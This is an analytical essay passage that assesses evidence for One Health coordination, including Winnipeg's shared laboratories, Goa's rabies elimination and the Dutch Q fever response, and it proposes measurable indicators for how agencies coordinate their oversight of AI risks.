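Since 1999, Canada has housed its high-security laboratories for human and animal diseases in one building in Winnipeg. The World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012) puts the running costs at $14.5 million a year, about 26% less than the $19.55 million for two separate laboratories. Scientists do the dangerous work in separate blocks but share services such as sample reception, waste treatment, power and safety training.

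The comparison is with two hypothetical separate laboratories, and it leaves out the cost of construction. The saving also comes from sharing a building, which two laboratories could do without working together on disease. The centre's common areas are meant to encourage collaboration, but the figures don't show whether its scientists identify outbreaks sooner. Agencies that test AI models could also save money by sharing secure rooms and computing power, but the saving would be equally weak evidence that they catch more of the dangerous models.

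The World Bank considered the Winnipeg data "too unique to be extrapolated", so its team assumed a percentage saving for each task, and a panel of experts judged these percentages reasonable. The team used them to estimate savings of $184 million to $506 million a year across 139 countries, but no country had measured these savings.

### Rabies in Goa

The best evidence that coordination improved health comes from Goa, an Indian state of about 1.5 million people. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, and most people catch it from dogs. From 2013, the charity Mission Rabies vaccinated dogs, taught schoolchildren how to avoid bites, and investigated animals that might be rabid. It later did this work in formal partnership with the state government. In 2017 its teams used a phone app that directed them to areas smaller than a village, and they vaccinated about 97,000 of an estimated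 137,000 dogs.

Gibson, Yale and colleagues (2022) report in *Elimination of human rabies in Goa, India* that recorded human deaths from rabies fell from 17 in 2014 to none in 2018 and 2019. Confirmed cases in dogs fell by 92%, from 10.6 a month to 0.8. Doctors and vets were looking harder for rabies by the end, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the fall.

The study has no comparison state, but differences within Goa suggest that vaccination helped reduce rabies. A district was less likely to have a rabid dog in a given month when more of its dogs were vaccinated. The last cases were in the north, next to unvaccinated dogs in the neighbouring state. A general decline across the region would probably not have produced this pattern.

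Gibson and colleagues used a model to estimate that the programme prevented 80 deaths and saved 2,249 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life otherwise lost to illness or early death), at a cost of $526 per year saved. The model compares the programme with no programme at all, so it supports mass vaccination but can't show what the partnership between agencies added. The paper's authors include staff of Mission Rabies, the state government and the company that made the vaccine.

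Goa's record since then shows how hard it can be to count even a few deaths. Herald Goa's *Goa registers first case of rabies death in 5 years* reported that a state health official had confirmed the first human death since September 2017. Free Press Journal's *Goa's Claim Of Rabies-Free Status Shattered After Recent Death* (2024) dates it to September 2023. Yet a table from India's Press Information Bureau (2025), the national government's press office, lists no deaths in Goa for 2023. In August 2026, Naziya K B's *Zero deaths on paper, fear in reality* (2026) still reported that the state had recorded none since 2017. One death hardly changes the verdict on the programme, but the national table omitted it even though the state had announced it. An outside check can help with such discrepancies. In September 2026, for example, the WHO (2026) validated the claim by India's neighbour Bhutan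 to have eliminated dog-transmitted rabies as a public health problem.

Models can also overestimate how long an intervention will work. *One Health: enabler of effective prevention, control and elimination* repeats an estimate that one mass vaccination of dogs in N'Djaména, the capital of Chad, could stop rabies transmission to people for at least six years. The city vaccinated its dogs in 2012 and 2013. According to *The importance of dog population contact network structures in rabies transmission*, the city had been finding about one rabid dog a week, then found none for nine months, but new cases appeared in October 2014.

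Coordination between vets and doctors could also save money in N'Djaména, because a doctor may not need to give a bite victim a full course of rabies injections if a vet can establish that the dog is healthy. *The Importance of a Participatory and Integrated One Health Approach* concludes that the city needs better communication between vets and doctors to turn its success with dogs into savings for public health. The six positive studies of coordination in Auplish and colleagues' review include studies of programmes in Haiti and Indonesia that investigate the dog after each bite.

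### Why coordination is hard to credit

Governments often set up joint structures after a crisis, when conditions are likely to improve anyway. Dutch Q fever cases dropped sharply in 2010, after the vaccination and the cull but before the Zoonoses Structure existed. Comparing cases in 2009 and 2012 would therefore make the structure look responsible for a fall that had mostly happened before it was set up.

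Prevented outbreaks also can't be observed, and severe outbreaks are rare. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of a severe outbreak each year. Its chance of ten years without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If coordination halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. A government that has had ten years without a severe outbreak therefore can't tell whether its committee worked. Researchers could learn more by pooling data from 30 such countries, where they would expect about 15 severe outbreaks in a decade without coordination and seven or eight with it. But countries that choose to coordinate may also be richer or better governed, which could explain any difference in outbreaks.

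Coordination usually comes with new funding, so it is hard to separate their effects. Goa's partnership, for example, also brought vaccination teams, a telephone hotline and a local rabies laboratory. A government could test the effect of coordination by giving two groups of districts the same budget and setting up joint offices in only one group. Few ministers would want to run that experiment, especially if a donor had paid for joint offices everywhere.

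The people who run a programme often evaluate it too, as they did in Italy and Goa. They know the data best, and Paternoster and colleagues published the yearly figures that reveal the weakness in their main result. But insiders also choose what to compare and what end date to use, and these choices can make a loss look like a saving.

### What supporters reply

The World Bank conceded in 2012 that there was no rigorous evidence that joint work made disease control more effective. It argued that comparing places with and without One Health, under similar ecological conditions, would be almost impossible. Supporters can fairly tell critics that nobody could produce such proof for pandemics, but that reply is less fair for blood tests or dog bites, which are frequent enough to be counted and compared.

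The World Bank relied on individual outbreaks instead. When West Nile virus reached the United States in 1999, officials were slow to link human cases with dead birds, and the CDC refused to test the birds because of limits on its mandate. In Malaysia, poor contact between medical, veterinary and wildlife services delayed the discovery that bats were passing Nipah virus to pigs, and more than 100 people died. In Mauritania, by contrast, cooperation with vets led doctors to identify Rift Valley fever, which they had mistaken for yellow fever.

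These cases illustrate how separate agencies can lose time and how a second profession can correct a mistake. We can't tell from them how often either happens, because people write up dramatic failures and rescues, not meetings where nobody learned anything. The World Bank itself acknowledged that calling a response late can be arbitrary.

Supporters also say that economic studies understate the benefits. Auplish and colleagues list effects that researchers often leave out for lack of data, including healthier ecosystems, trade, tourism and the distress of victims' families. This is a good reason not to treat a small measured return as the full value of a programme. But the studies leave out costs too. Paternoster and colleagues could put a price on the Italian officials' meetings, but not on the time the officials spent on calls and emails.

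A more practical answer is to trace information from one sector to a decision in another. In Emilia-Romagna, for example, officials found the virus in animals or mosquitoes, a province started testing donated blood, and laboratories removed infected donations. The animal data changed how the blood was handled, and we can see this without knowing how many people would otherwise have fallen ill.

### Measures for AI oversight

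Agencies that oversee AI could follow information in the same way. The measures below are suggestions based on the One Health record.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Days from the first report until every affected sector has notice | Whether some sectors regularly hear late | Problems nobody reports, and notices too vague to use |
| Share of requests to developers that repeat another agency's request | Work that agencies could share | Questions that no agency asks |
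| Share of planted faults that agencies identify in a joint exercise | Whether they can combine evidence under time pressure | Dangers the organisers didn't imagine, and political pressure |
| Days until operators in each sector have protected most affected systems | How long people remain exposed | Systems missing from the operators' lists, and attacks before the first report |

The first measure should use the slowest sector instead of the average. If the first report arrives at time *t₀* and sector *i* receives notice at time *tᵢ*, the delay is

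max(*tᵢ*) − *t₀*

Suppose bank supervisors hear about an AI risk after one day, energy regulators after three and health regulators after 35. The average delay is 13 days, which hides the five-week delay for health regulators.

The agencies would also have to agree on what counts as notice. In the Mythos case, officials spoke to bank chiefs on the day of Anthropic's announcement, while Health-ISAC published its warning to hospitals 35 days later. But hospitals could read the announcement on the first day, so a measure that counted any public statement would show no delay. A better definition would require a message to the sector that identifies the systems at risk and explains what to do. Agencies could still improve their score by recording the first report late or by forwarding every minor complaint to everyone. The person who files the report should therefore receive a dated receipt, and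 the agencies should publish how many of their warnings turned out to be false.

Developers can most easily count repeated requests, since they receive them all. An agency that asks for a test result another agency already has wastes the developer's time and probably its own. Independent tests should not count as repeats, because their value comes from not relying on the first agency's work. A low count can also be a bad sign, since a health regulator that never asks a developer anything creates no duplication. The agencies should therefore also report how many of them received each answer.

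Because real disasters are rare, agencies can use joint exercises to test how well they coordinate. Organisers could give a health regulator, a bank supervisor and an energy regulator one piece of evidence each about the faulty update in the earlier example, then see whether they realise that the same model is responsible. They could also randomly assign some teams to a new shared reporting system and have the others rely on their usual contacts. With enough teams, this would provide the comparison that the World Bank thought almost impossible for outbreaks. However, staff behave differently when they know it is an exercise, and organisers who want a good result can make the fault easy to find. An outside body such as GAO could choose the scenarios and check whether agencies had corrected the weaknesses found in the previous exercise.

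Of these measures, the time it takes to protect systems is the most closely related to actual harm. It would also show when a hospital received a warning promptly but had nobody to install the fix. Part of any improvement might come from new staff or better software, so the agencies would also need to record spending in each sector.

The number of reported AI incidents would be a poor measure of success. In Goa, reported dog bites rose from 785 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 1,430 in 2019, while human rabies deaths fell to zero. Gibson and colleagues think the education campaign may have made people more likely to seek treatment. A good AI reporting system could also lead people to report more incidents, and a minister who judged it by that number might close it just as it started to work.

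All of these measures need a baseline. If agencies start recording delays only after a new coordinating body opens, they will have nothing to compare its results with. They could reconstruct some earlier delays from emails and meeting records, but they would have to do so before the officials who handled those warnings moved to other jobs.
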